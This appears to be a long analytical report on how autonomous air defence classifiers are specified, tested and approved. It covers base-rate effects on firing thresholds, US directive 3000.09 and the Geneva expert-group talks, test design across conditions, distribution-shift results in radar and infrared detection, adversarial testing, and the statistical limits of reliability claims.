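In the quiet sky, ten out of eleven "hostile" labels are wrong, although the classifier has not changed. On average, "hostile" labels fall short of the 0.98 threshold in both the quiet sky and the raid. The last row shows the false alarm rate that would meet the threshold in each case if the classifier still detected 99% of hostile tracks. The rate required in the quiet sky is about 110 times lower than in the raid.

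This matters most for a weapon tuned for war but used in a crisis. A classifier trained on data in which one track in ten is hostile has those odds, 1 to 9, built into its scores. Suppose it gives a contact a score of 0.98, or odds of 49 to 1. The likelihood ratio from the sensor evidence is then 49 × 9, or 441. If only one track in 1,000 is hostile in the crisis, the correct odds are 441 to 999, a probability of 31%. The display still shows 98%, and a weapon with a threshold of 0.98 fires at a contact that is probably not hostile. To require a true probability of 98% in the crisis, the commander would have to raise the threshold to about 0.9998.

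Even this calculation is optimistic, because it assumes that attackers and non-attackers each look the same in a crisis as they do in a war. Rival patrols that probe the defences look more like attackers than airliners do. A mistaken engagement in a crisis might also start a war, so L_wrong is higher than in wartime, while real targets are scarcer. The 2005 review of Patriot raised a similar concern about skies full of friendly aircraft.

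One remedy is to have commanders enter the expected mix of traffic as a setting instead of building it into the classifier. Someone then has to estimate the mix, which is hardest in a crisis. A setting that is right for a tense but peaceful week will make the weapon slow to react to the first salvo of a surprise attack. The requirement should therefore set error limits for at least two situations, a crisis and a war, and specify who has the authority to switch between them.

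### What US policy requires

The main US rules are in *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The 2023 version requires testing and training to provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will function as anticipated in realistic conditions, against opponents who adapt and use countermeasures. The weapon must also complete its engagements within the time and area its commanders intend. If it can't, it has to break off or ask the operator.

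The directive makes the same trade-off as the threshold formula but puts no numbers on it. An "unintended engagement" is force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target, which would cover an attack on the rival fighter that the software correctly identified. In the directive, minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". The amount of testing has to match the potential consequences of an unintended engagement, so a larger L_wrong calls for stronger evidence. "Failure" includes the effects of decoys, jamming, human error and unanticipated situations, so a developer can't excuse a wrong shot by showing that the software ran as written.

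The directive does not set an acceptable level for any weapon. It leaves that to officials, and has the under secretary for research and engineering oversee the development of minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, expected this provision to help answer how safe a weapon has to be before it is approved.

Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, also pointed out that the earlier version required testing to "ensure" that weapons would work as intended. He called the new phrase, "provide sufficient confidence", "a softer requirement". It is also closer to what testing can do, since no finite number of tests can ensure that a classifier will be right about the next contact. The weakness is that "sufficient" would allow one programme to require 90% confidence that false alarms are below 1 in 1,000, and another to require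 99% confidence that they are below 1 in 50,000.

Other changes in 2023 were stricter. The limit on area was new, and Scharre read it as ruling out weapons that are unbounded in time and geography. A weapon that senior officials have approved now needs new approval if its algorithms, targets, operating environment or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially. Moving a battery from a war to a tense border might count as a new environment, although the directive doesn't mention the mix of traffic. Human Rights Watch (2023) wrote that the revision did not radically change the 2012 policy and was an inadequate response to the risks.

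The senior review also has a large exemption for weapons that defend bases or crewed ships against sudden or massed attacks, provided an operator supervises them and they target objects rather than people. Patriot and Aegis were doing roughly this kind of work when they were involved in the shootdowns of 2003 and 2024. Exempt weapons must still be tested, but three of the Pentagon's most senior officials do not have to approve the results. Scharre noted that the 2023 text extended the exemption to weapons without personnel beside them to shut them down by hand. For weapons that are not exempt, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

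Evidence on how closely developers follow Pentagon guidance on AI is limited. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, surveyed ten officials about ten military AI projects, some of which identify targets automatically. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's responsible AI tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment (KJZZ, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026). The tenets come from a 2021 memo, not from Directive 3000.09, and some of the projects were at an early stage. Ten projects are also weak evidence about the rest of the more than 300. Still, testers have no reason to look for something the requirement leaves out.

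### The overdue update and the new targeting doctrine

In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), defines reliability as performing as required, without failure, under given conditions, and robustness as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". Robustness is much harder to turn into a requirement, because a tester can sample the listed conditions but nobody has a list of all the others. An assessor can usually require only that an autonomous weapon detect when it has left its listed conditions and hold fire.

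The 90 days ran out on 3 September. As of early December 2026 the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version, so the 2023 text is still the public standard. The memorandum also called for standard methods of testing AI for national security within 120 days, but it allows classified versions, which outsiders may never see.

Meanwhile the Pentagon is trying to field these weapons faster. It is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's drone programmes together. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported a target of 1 October 2027 for its initial operations. A separate memo, signed in September, tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using counter-drone systems, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. That memo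 concerns approvals and does not change the rules for firing, but it follows the same reasoning as the threshold formula. A drone that gets through while a defence awaits approval is also a miss, so an approval process that counts only wrong engagements will be too cautious.

The US military also approved a revision of its targeting doctrine in April 2026. Bloomberg News reviewed the document, and NDTV republished its report. The doctrine says that humans currently initiate actions, but it envisages a future with "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and says that the speed of war and rivals' progress in AI may require "completely autonomous systems". It also warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not provide them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop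 for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. This is compatible with the doctrine's chapter, which is about the future. A shift to human monitoring would require assessors to set stricter error limits, because a false alarm rate of 1% may be tolerable while someone checks each label but not once a human only monitors.

It is also unclear what counts as the weapon. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the software that combines sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right, as well as the drone or missile. This makes sense for classification, because if one network classifies targets for twenty batteries, a requirement that covers only the launcher leaves out the part most likely to misclassify them.

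### What the expert group in Geneva agreed

International rules are even less specific about numbers. In the Geneva talks, a group of governmental experts (GGE) drafts text under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular weapons. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft, would have prohibited the use of lethal autonomous weapons whose effects in attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law of war requires. Under the draft, states were to ensure that the people responsible could adequately anticipate and control the effects, for example by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. The draft also called for realistic testing, reviews of significant modifications, and safeguards to stop a system from significantly changing its own mission parameters.

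"Anticipated" is a standard of predictability, and a weapon could meet it without being accurate. The limits in the draft are useful partly because they work even when nobody knows the error rate. If one engagement in 50 is wrong, a weapon that may fire twice before a human must renew its permission will average 0.04 wrong engagements in that period, and one that may fire 100 times will average two. Even if the error rate is ten times higher than expected, the first weapon can't make more than two mistakes. But two could be enough to cause a crisis if the aircraft belong to a nuclear-armed state.

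The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Its chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, presented it to diplomats the following week, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. He said that the report characterises lethal autonomous weapons, affirms that the law of war applies to them, and requires control and human judgement. It also includes measures to reduce risk, based on a requirement that people can understand the weapons' use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. His summary does not repeat the draft's phrase about effects that cannot be "anticipated and limited", so states may not have agreed to the December wording.

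Parts of the draft were dropped. France listed several missing elements, including legal reviews of modified systems, limits on a system changing its own mission parameters, and the technical characteristics of tests. An assessor would notice these gaps, because a system modified after testing is no longer the system that was tested. Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute, but didn't name the delegations or the changes. According to UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*, the Washington Post did, reporting that the US and Russia secured the removal of requirements that systems operate "predictably" and "reliably", and that a human verify a target identified by AI before a strike.

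Russia told the same UN session that existing law fully covers these weapons and that it saw no convincing argument for further restrictions or prohibitions. It said the weapons could reduce the harm done in war and that states should choose their own forms of human control. The US praised the agreed text, especially on control and human judgement, but said the group had needed more time on how existing law applies and on when states should review modified systems. Neither delegation explained at the session why it might have opposed the words "predictably" and "reliably".

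The case against those words is reasonable, but vagueness is a weak reason to delete "reliably" and put nothing in its place. The word does mean little without conditions and an error rate, and states that disagree about a weapon would disagree about whether it is reliable. But "sufficient confidence" is just as vague, and the US uses it because officials can later attach numbers to it. A stronger objection is that a duty to verify every target could rule out automatic defences against missiles that arrive within seconds, where an error may be less likely to kill civilians than a failure to fire. An exception for defence against missiles would have met that objection.

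The November 2026 review conference gave the experts two more years and asked them to recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding, but gave them no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Anews reported that the ICRC regretted this and urged states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target humans, and to restrict the rest. The ICRC cited a call by 163 states at the UN General Assembly to negotiate an instrument.

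A ban on unpredictable weapons would need a definition that testers can apply. The ICRC considers every autonomous weapon unpredictable to some degree, so the ban has to set a limit on how unpredictable a weapon may be. The definition would have to specify who makes the prediction, with what training, for which contacts, and how often they may be wrong. For example, a rule might require that trained operators correctly predict whether the weapon will fire in 95% of ambiguous cases. Neither the December draft nor the directive includes such a figure.

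## Testing classification across conditions

Testers have to show that the air defence battery meets its requirement, for example that the system labels at most 1 in 50,000 airliners as hostile in rain no heavier than 10 mm an hour. They then choose the conditions to test, collect or simulate radar tracks in them, score the classifier in each, and search for the point where its accuracy becomes too low. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) advises the government teams that test autonomous systems during development. It isn't a directive, although Pentagon regulations require some of the methods it describes.

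### Factors and levels

A factor is anything that might change how the classifier labels a contact and that testers can set or at least record. Its levels are the values at which they test it. Distance, for example, might have levels of 10, 25 and 40 km.

Many of the conditions to test can be worked out from physics. An aircraft's radar echo is 1/256 as strong at 40 km as at 10 km, because echo strength falls with the fourth power of distance. The echo also depends on the aircraft's angle to the radar and on whether it carries external fuel tanks. Rain, birds, wind turbines and wear in the radar's parts matter too. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a survey of target recognition in radar images, gives a similar list that also includes jamming and sensors new to the classifier. For a thermal camera, the time of day also matters. *ThermalDiffusion* (2025) notes that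 water looks cooler than the surrounding land by day and warmer after sunset, so a boat may stand out differently at night.

The Department of Defense lists ten weather factors, along with terrain, clutter, threats and friendly forces, and estimates that the combinations could number in the billions to trillions. Thirty factors with two levels each already give about a billion. Testers therefore have to leave factors out, and each time they do, they assume that the factor doesn't matter. Few people would have thought to list the radar's reference to north, the factor that led to the shootdown of flight 752.

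A structured hazard analysis can find some of the forgotten factors. In system-theoretic process analysis, a team lists the ways an action could do harm, such as firing too early or failing to stop, and works back to the possible causes of each. The guidebook describes a team that applied this method to an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network. The aircraft had already been through the mandatory safety processes, but the team found 50 more safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes to the flight test procedures.

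### Which combinations to test

Suppose the battery's testers keep six factors with three levels each:

| Factor | Levels |
|---|---|
| Distance | 10, 25, 40 km |
| Viewing angle | Nose, side, tail |
| Rain | None, 5, 10 mm an hour |
| Clutter | Empty sky, birds, wind turbines |
| Radar wear | New, mid-life, due for overhaul |
| Target variant | Standard, external fuel tanks, modified airframe |

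Six factors with three settings each make 729 combinations. Starting from the easiest combination and changing one factor at a time would take only 13 tests. But those tests would miss the failure of a classifier that works in heavy rain at 10 km and in clear air at 40 km, but not in heavy rain at 40 km.

A full factorial design tests all 729 combinations. It reveals any failure that depends on these levels, however many factors have to coincide.

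A pairwise design includes every pair of levels of every two factors at least once. Six factors form 15 pairs, each with nine pairs of levels, so the design must cover 135 pairs of levels, and one test covers 15 of them. Twelve well-chosen tests are enough. A standard design with 18 tests covers every pair exactly twice, so heavy rain at 40 km would appear in two of them. A failure that requires heavy rain, a range of 40 km and a tail-on view together might not appear at all, because 18 tests can include at most 360 of the 540 ways to combine levels of three factors.

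An adaptive design uses early results to choose later tests. If the classifier does worst in heavy rain at 40 km in the 18 pairwise tests, testers can run every combination that includes both conditions. There are 81 of these, and two have already been run, so the other 79 bring the total to 97 tests. Testers might then discover that the classifier fails only for aircraft flying away.

| Design | Combinations | Tracks, at 50 per combination | Main weakness |
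|---|---|---|---|
| Full factorial | 729 | 36,450 | Cost |
| Pairwise | 18 | 900 | Misses many failures that need three or more factors |
| Adaptive | 97 in this example | 4,850 | Misses failures that the first round gave no hint of |

The number of tracks each combination needs depends on the error limit. An adaptive design also makes the average score hard to interpret. Testers run most of their tests where the classifier does badly, so its accuracy across all 97 combinations will usually be lower than in service.

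The Department of Defense favours the adaptive approach, which it calls sequential testing. Choosing which combinations to test is the seventh of its eight planning steps. Before that, testers should agree on priorities with the people who will rely on the results, break the system into parts, and list the inputs, the outputs and the conditions they cannot control.

Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, were more pessimistic about designed experiments. They argued that an advanced autonomous system can be in so many states, and respond so unevenly to small changes, that no such design can guarantee adequate coverage. Random sampling doesn't solve this, because nobody knows how often each situation will occur. They thought testers would have to search for problem areas, though traditional tests would still work for systems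 that decide by simple thresholds or combine a few sensors. This seems right. The 729 combinations may be more than enough for the transponder rule, but for a neural network even the full factorial design doesn't test distances between 25 and 40 km or any factor not on the list.

### Simulation and live trials

Testers can simulate all 729 combinations but can flight-test only a few, and for some they have to wait for rain. According to the Department of Defense, methods that cover many circumstances rely on simplifying assumptions, while the most accurate tests are slow, expensive and few.

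Its recommended cycle starts with large batches of simulated tests on one part of the system, such as the classifier and the sensor that feeds it. The results sort conditions into those where that part easily succeeds, those where it certainly fails, and those where the outcome is uncertain. Testers then run more realistic tests, including live ones, mainly in the uncertain conditions. If the results match the simulation, testers add more components or conditions and start another cycle. If they don't, testers look for the fault in the simulation, fix it and run the batch again.

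In the battery's case, the simulation might predict success in 500 combinations, failure in 80 and an uncertain result in 149. Flying only the 149 saves money, but the simulation must be right about the 500. If the simulated wind turbines lack moving blades, the classifier may look reliable near turbines, and testers won't run live flights there to check. They can reduce this risk by also flying a few combinations picked at random from the 500.

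The guidebook also recommends running the weapon's actual software inside the simulation where practical, and comparing both the average and the spread of simulated and live results. It states a preference for government-owned simulations, which keep the evaluation separate from the developer's goals. It says simulation should complement live testing rather than replace it.

Live trials are also limited by small samples, tight budgets and controlled surroundings that leave out the complications of real operations, according to *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2024). Ordinary air traffic is one cheap source of real data, since a battery can classify passing airliners with its launchers switched off. This could produce thousands of tracks for measuring false alarms, but no tracks of attacking aircraft.

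Developers also use simulation to create training data, partly because confidentiality limits the supply of labelled military infrared images, according to *YOLOatr* (2025). But classifiers that learn from synthetic data don't always perform well on real data. *SimD3* (2026) presents computer-generated images of drones, some with payloads, together with birds that a detector might confuse with them. A modified detector consistently beat a standard one on two sets of real images that neither had seen, but the paper describes the transfer from synthetic to real images as challenging. Both detectors had trouble with drones that filled very few pixels.

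Another method turns colour photographs into infrared images. *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (2026) applies it to vehicles filmed from drones. The performance of these image generators also depends on conditions such as time of day. In *ThermalDiffusion*, generators did slightly better when their training images came from the same part of the day as the test images, and training on day and night images together did not remove this dependence. An evaluator who tests a night-time classifier on generated images therefore also has to check how well the generator produces night-time images.

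If the same simulator produces both the training data and the test data, the classifier can learn the simulator's peculiarities. Simulated rain might always have the same texture, for example. A classifier that relied on that texture would score well in simulated storms but could fail in real ones.

### Why a random split overstates field performance

The same thing can happen with real data. Developers commonly shuffle one dataset, train the classifier on most of it and test on the rest, according to Colijn and Podar (2025) in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a white paper critical of these weapons. The test score fairly predicts performance in service only if the data there resemble the dataset as closely as its training and test parts resemble each other.

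One reason they won't is that random splits put near-duplicates in both the training and test sets. Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 flights with 200 radar snapshots each, and a program randomly assigns 70% of the snapshots to training. For about 91% of the test snapshots, the training set then contains the snapshot taken immediately before or after on the same flight. The classifier can score well by recognising flights it has already seen.

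A random split also leaves any coincidental pattern in the dataset in both the training and test data. If every hostile track came from a desert trial in June and every civilian track from a coastal radar in winter, the classifier could separate them by their background noise, and the test couldn't reveal this.

The remedy is to hold out whole flights, sites, radars or seasons for testing. The Department of Defense calls for test data that are independent of the training data, a separate set for tuning the classifier, and regular updates as conditions and threats change. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* notes that the department holds sensitive data that it may be unable to share with developers. This makes training harder, but it may give government testers data well suited to a final test, because the developer has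 never seen them.

### Changed conditions in radar images

Experiments on radar images show that the difference can be large. Much of this research uses MSTAR, a public set of images of ten military vehicles that US military research agencies released in the late 1990s. The images come from synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which combines echoes received along a moving aircraft's path into a picture. In the standard test, networks train on images taken looking down at 17 degrees and classify images taken at 15 degrees, now with about 99% accuracy. *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* (2025) describes harder versions with test images taken at 30 or 45 degrees.

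Researchers have known since 2004 that the standard score is misleading, because the training and test images show the vehicles on the same ground. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) measured the effect with a modern network. The network scored 99.1% on the full images and 98.5% with only the vehicle visible. It still scored 73.3% when the vehicle was blanked out of every training and test image, leaving only a narrow frame of ground, compared with 10% for guessing.

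Shaya ran the same experiments on ATRNet-STAR, a newer and much larger set with 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene. On a random 70/30 split, the network scored 90.8% with the vehicle in the image and 63.3% with it removed. Guessing would give 2.5%. Shaya then trained it on two simple scenes, sandstone and bare soil, and tested it in factory, urban and woodland scenes. Accuracy was 96.8% on held-out images from the training scenes and 22.8% on the new ones. Hiding the background raised the score on new scenes to 30.8%, so the unfamiliar backgrounds had been causing some of the errors.

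But the background explains only part of the drop. With only the vehicle and the ground right beside it visible, accuracy still fell from 94.7% to 30.8%. The vehicles themselves may look different on radar in the new scenes. The held-out images may also include near-duplicates of training images, which would make the accuracy on familiar scenes too high.

Pretraining a network on more radar images did not solve the problem. SARATR-X, pretrained on about 180,000 of them, scored 16.8% on the new scenes. On the standard tests, it relied on the background more than the first network, which was pretrained on ordinary photographs.

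Angle affected accuracy nearly as much as scene did. With the amount of training data fixed, accuracy averaged 57% when the test angle was 15 degrees from the nearest training angle, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees. Networks trained on a single angle scored between 83% and 89% at that angle. Spreading the same number of images over more angles didn't help, because each angle then had fewer images. More data at every angle might have helped, but Shaya didn't test that.

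Another of Shaya's experiments shows why testers need a separate score for each category. A network learned all 40 vehicle types at 15 degrees but only 30 of them at 60 degrees. Tested at 60 degrees, it correctly identified 68.6% of the images of those 30 types and 9.0% of the images of the other ten. It labelled 89.5% of the images of the ten types as one of the 30 it knew at that angle. It would have correctly identified more images of the ten types, 22.4%, if it had seen no vehicles at 60 degrees during training. An overall score of about 54% would have hidden how poorly it did on those ten types. If a weapon's library similarly covered a rival's fighters from every angle but the rival's tanker aircraft from only a few, the weapon might label a tanker as a fighter.

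Shaya's paper is a preprint by a single researcher. Most of its results concern civilian vehicles on the ground, so the sizes of the drops don't apply to an air defence radar. The causes could still apply, because an air defence classifier can also learn a test site's background or lack data from some angles. Testers can check whether a classifier has learned the background by removing the target from the data and seeing whether the classifier still gets the answer right.

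### Changed conditions in infrared images and sound

In *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?*, Lenhard, Kels and Koch (2026) studied a simpler task, finding drones in thermal images. They scored detectors from 0 to 1 on how many drones the detectors found and how many of the detections were right. In one dataset, two cameras, an InfraTec and a FLIR, had filmed the same flights. On InfraTec images, a detector trained on InfraTec images scored 0.690, and one trained on FLIR images scored 0.459. On FLIR images, the InfraTec-trained detector scored 0.614, almost as high as the FLIR-trained detector's 0.625. The cameras also differed in viewpoint and field of view, so the hardware may not explain the whole difference.

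Detectors sometimes did better when they were trained on a different dataset from the one used to test them. A detector trained on CST Anti-UAV, a large and varied dataset, scored 0.751 on the FLIR images, higher than the detector trained on FLIR images. But the same detector missed 99.9% of the drones in a dataset of false-colour images. A tester who knows only that a camera is new can't predict how well a classifier will handle its images.

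Even on its own dataset, the CST detector missed 53.7% of the drones overall, and this average hides large differences:

| Condition | Drones missed |
|---|---|
| Over water | 11.9% |
| Against the sky | 22.2% |
| Against mountains | 51.1% |
| Against jungle | 58.2% |
| Against buildings | 64.3% |
| In urban areas | 67.8% |
| Drone clearly warmer or cooler than its surroundings | 37.7% |
| Drone about as warm as its surroundings | 65.3% |

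The detector would stay within a 25% miss limit over water or against the sky, but exceed it in every other condition. That includes buildings, even though they appeared in 43% of the training images.

Other infrared results vary just as much. *Rethinking Evaluation of Infrared Small Target Detection* (2025) reports that one detector scored 0.608, 0.543, 0.291 and 0.001 on four datasets, including satellite images of tiny ships. Adding a colour camera may help, but neither sensor is always more robust. *AVID* (2026) estimated upper limits on the error in telling birds from drones. The limit was lower for colour images under general blur (0.186, against 0.204 for infrared) but slightly lower for infrared under motion blur (0.215, against 0.222 for colour).

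Performance sometimes stays stable in new conditions. *Improving acoustic drone detection generalization through pretraining and data augmentation* (2026) set acoustic drone detectors to a false alarm rate of 1% on one collection of background sounds. On a different collection of traffic noise, the rate was between 0.8% and 1.1%, probably in large part because the two collections were similar. Some changes in conditions are therefore harmless, but testers have to measure each one to find out which.

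| Change | Familiar conditions | Changed conditions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles in new scenes (Shaya) | 96.8% right | 22.8% right | 74 points worse |
| Vehicles seen at 60 degrees after training at 15 (Shaya) | 88.0% right | 22.4% right | 66 points worse |
| InfraTec images after training on FLIR (Lenhard and colleagues) | Score 0.690 | Score 0.459 | 0.231 worse |
| FLIR images after training on InfraTec (Lenhard and colleagues) | Score 0.625 | Score 0.614 | 0.011 worse |
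| Drone sounds in new traffic noise (*Improving acoustic drone detection generalization through pretraining and data augmentation*) | 1% false alarms (target) | 0.8–1.1% false alarms | Almost none |

### Finding where accuracy falls

Separate scores for each condition show where a classifier passes or fails. Testers also need to find the boundary between passing and failing conditions, because commanders have to know how close to it they are operating.

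When only one factor varies, the search is simple. Suppose the battery must label at least 95% of attacking aircraft as hostile, and it labels 97% correctly in rain of 10 mm an hour but only 80% at 20 mm. Testers try 15 mm next. If the battery falls below 95% there, the boundary lies between 10 and 15 mm, and they try 12.5 mm. Five such steps locate the boundary to within about 0.3 mm an hour.

This works only if accuracy falls steadily as conditions get harder, which isn't always true. The detector that Lenhard and colleagues trained on CST missed 70.5% of the tiniest drones and 34.3% of small ones, but 69.0% of medium-sized ones, even though one might expect larger drones to be easier to find. Medium-sized drones made up no more than about 1% of the dataset's examples, which probably explains the failure. A tester who checked only the smaller sizes and assumed the detector would work on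 anything larger would have missed this failure.

The boundary also depends on combinations of factors. The battery might cope with 14 mm of rain an hour at 10 km but only 8 mm at 40 km, which is below its requirement. The Department of Defense recommends software that searches a simulation for conditions where the output changes quickly or differs sharply from the usual pattern. It also describes automatic domain randomization, which varies the weather, terrain, sensor noise and position of objects to create large numbers of test cases. Random variation can find isolated failures far from any known boundary. Both methods depend on the simulation, and an expert has to set realistic ranges for the variations.

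If the boundary falls inside the required conditions, developers can improve the classifier, or commanders can restrict the weapon, for example by making it hold fire beyond 25 km in heavy rain. An improved classifier needs testing on new data, because the old test cases helped shape it and passing them again is weak evidence.

### Decoys and other deception

Unlike bad weather, an opponent looks for the classifier's weak points. Suppose the battery mislabels one in 1,000 approaches that testers pick at random. An opponent who discovers one of those errors can use the same approach every time, so the error rate against that opponent could be close to 100%. Instead of average accuracy, testers therefore need to measure the worst result that an opponent with given resources could cause.

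The requirement should state what that opponent knows about the weapon, what equipment it has, and how many times it can observe the weapon's reactions before an attack. It should also cover errors in both directions. An attacker wants the battery to label a bomber as an airliner, or to waste missiles on decoys. Someone who wants to provoke a war might try to make the battery fire at a harmless aircraft. Tests that count only missed attackers would not measure this second danger, which matters most between nuclear-armed states.

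The Department of Defense describes adversarial testing as a repeated search for weaknesses. Simulated enemy forces and AI probe the system, and testers work out what each weakness could lead to. The attacks change as testers learn more about the system. Teams that play the enemy continue the search after the weapon enters service.

A useful score is the time, knowledge and equipment the testing team needed to cause a serious error. A weapon that resists experts for months should score far higher than one that a small team fools in an afternoon. But even a high score shows only that this team did not find a way to fool the weapon. The guidebook acknowledges that testers' assumptions about an adversary may not match the real threat. An opponent may also have years to prepare.

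A state also has good reason to keep the results of adversarial tests secret, since a list of successful deceptions would help its enemies. Outsiders may therefore learn that a weapon passed these tests without learning what they included.

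## How much the tests prove, and for how long

Suppose the air defence battery classifies 3,000 airliner tracks in a test and labels none of them hostile. It could still make that mistake in use, because a classifier that mislabels one airliner in 10,000 would pass the same test about three times in four. Testers can calculate how high the error rate could still be after a clean result, but that limit applies only to the software, sensors and surroundings they tested, and all of these change.

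### Sample sizes for rare errors

Let *p* be the probability that the classifier mislabels a contact. If errors are independent, the chance of *n* trials without one is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Testers find the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

This value is the 95% upper bound on the error rate. If the true rate were higher, a test with no errors would have had less than a 5% chance of happening. To claim an error rate of at most 1 in 1,000, testers need 2,995 trials without an error. If they see one error, they need more trials to rule out a classifier with a higher error rate that made only one error by chance.

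| Errors seen | Trials needed to claim 1 in 1,000 | Trials needed to claim 1 in 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | About 149,800 |
| 1 | About 4,740 | About 237,200 |
| 2 | About 6,300 | About 314,800 |

The example requirement allows the battery to label at most 1 in 50,000 airliners as hostile, and showing that it meets this limit takes about 150,000 airliner tracks without an error. The requirement also allows the battery to miss 5% of attacking aircraft, which takes only 59 trials without a miss to show. Airliner tracks are much easier to collect than trials with attacking aircraft.

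Testing becomes impractical if the claim has to hold separately in every condition. Running 2,995 trials in each of the 729 combinations of distance, angle, rain and other factors takes about 2.18 million trials. With only 50 tracks per combination, a test with no errors shows only that the error rate in that combination is below about 5.8%, which is far too weak to support a claimed error rate of 1 in 1,000.

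Even a good classifier would fail many of these tests. If its true error rate were 1 in 10,000 in all 729 combinations, a tenth of the claimed rate, it would still make at least one error in about 189 of them. A classifier with an error rate just over 1 in 1,000 in every combination would make no errors in about 36 of them by luck. Testers therefore shouldn't treat one error as proof of a weak spot, or one error-free test as proof that a condition is safe.

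### Testing for the expected mix of conditions

An operational profile lists how often each kind of input will occur in service. If testers draw 2,995 tracks at random according to this profile and see no errors, they can claim an error rate of at most 1 in 1,000 averaged over it. This takes about 1/729 as many trials as testing every combination, but the average changes when the mix of conditions changes. For example:

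| Condition | Error rate | Share of contacts, normal week | Share of contacts, crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear sky | 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 80% |
| Rain | 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 10% |
| Heavy rain near wind turbines | 1 in 50 | 1% | 10% |
| Average error rate | | About 1 in 2,600 | About 1 in 460 |

The classifier is the same in both columns, but its average error rate is almost six times higher in the crisis. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) uses a similar calculation for learned classifiers. It estimates the chance of misclassification in many small regions of the possible inputs and weights each region by how often the system will encounter it. The paper tries the method on underwater and ground robots, which face no opponent, but an enemy could change the battery's profile by sending every attack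 past the wind turbines.

### When trials are not independent

The 3/*n* rule assumes that errors in different trials are independent, but errors on radar tracks often are not. Thirty airliners that pass on the same day share weather and radar alignment, so a fault that affects one may affect all.

Survey statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of trials in each group and ρ measures how alike the results within a group are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The result is an approximate number of independent trials. If testers collect 3,000 clean tracks over 100 days, with 30 a day, the claim weakens quickly as ρ rises:

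| ρ | Equivalent independent trials | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.2 | About 440 | 0.7% |
| 1 | 100 | 3% |

Recording more tracks per day hardly helps if ρ is high. Testers learn more by spreading the same number of tracks over more days, sites and radars.

If test results may be correlated, a long record without failures can also be a reason for doubt. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) calculates the least confidence an assessor could justify after a series of tests without failures. In one example, the assessor begins 75% confident that the software fails at most once in 100,000 demands, and wants to show that it fails at most once in 10,000. If the assessor suspects at all that successive results are positively correlated, tests without failures first raise this minimum confidence but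 eventually lower it. The lack of failures may mean that the test cases are too easy or that the scoring misses failures.

A few failures followed by enough clean runs can leave an assessor more confident than no failures at all, because the failures show that the test can detect them. Weapon testers can get some of this reassurance more easily by adding deliberately mislabeled tracks to the test and checking that the scoring catches them.

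Salako and Zhao make an exception for software that might contain no faults. More clean runs never lower the minimum confidence in such software, though that confidence may level off below certainty. If an assessor begins 70% sure that the software is perfect and sees a 10% chance of positive correlation, Salako and Zhao's formula puts the limit at about 87.5%. The exception could apply to a short transponder rule, but hardly to a neural network, whose developers expect some errors.

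### The limits of testing

Two papers from 1993 explain why testing alone can't establish very high reliability. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A single copy would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or about 1.1 million years, before its first failure. Even with 10,000 copies tested at once, the first failure would take about 114 years on average.

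Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what an observer with no prior opinion should conclude from a period *t*₀ without failure. On their assumptions, the probability that the software runs for a further period *t* without failing is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

The software therefore has only a 50:50 chance of running for as long again without failing. By the same reasoning, a battery that has classified 3,000 tracks without an error would have a 50% chance of classifying the next 3,000 without one. If twenty batteries run the same classifier and each receives another 3,000 tracks, the chance that none makes an error is 3,000/63,000, or just under 5%.

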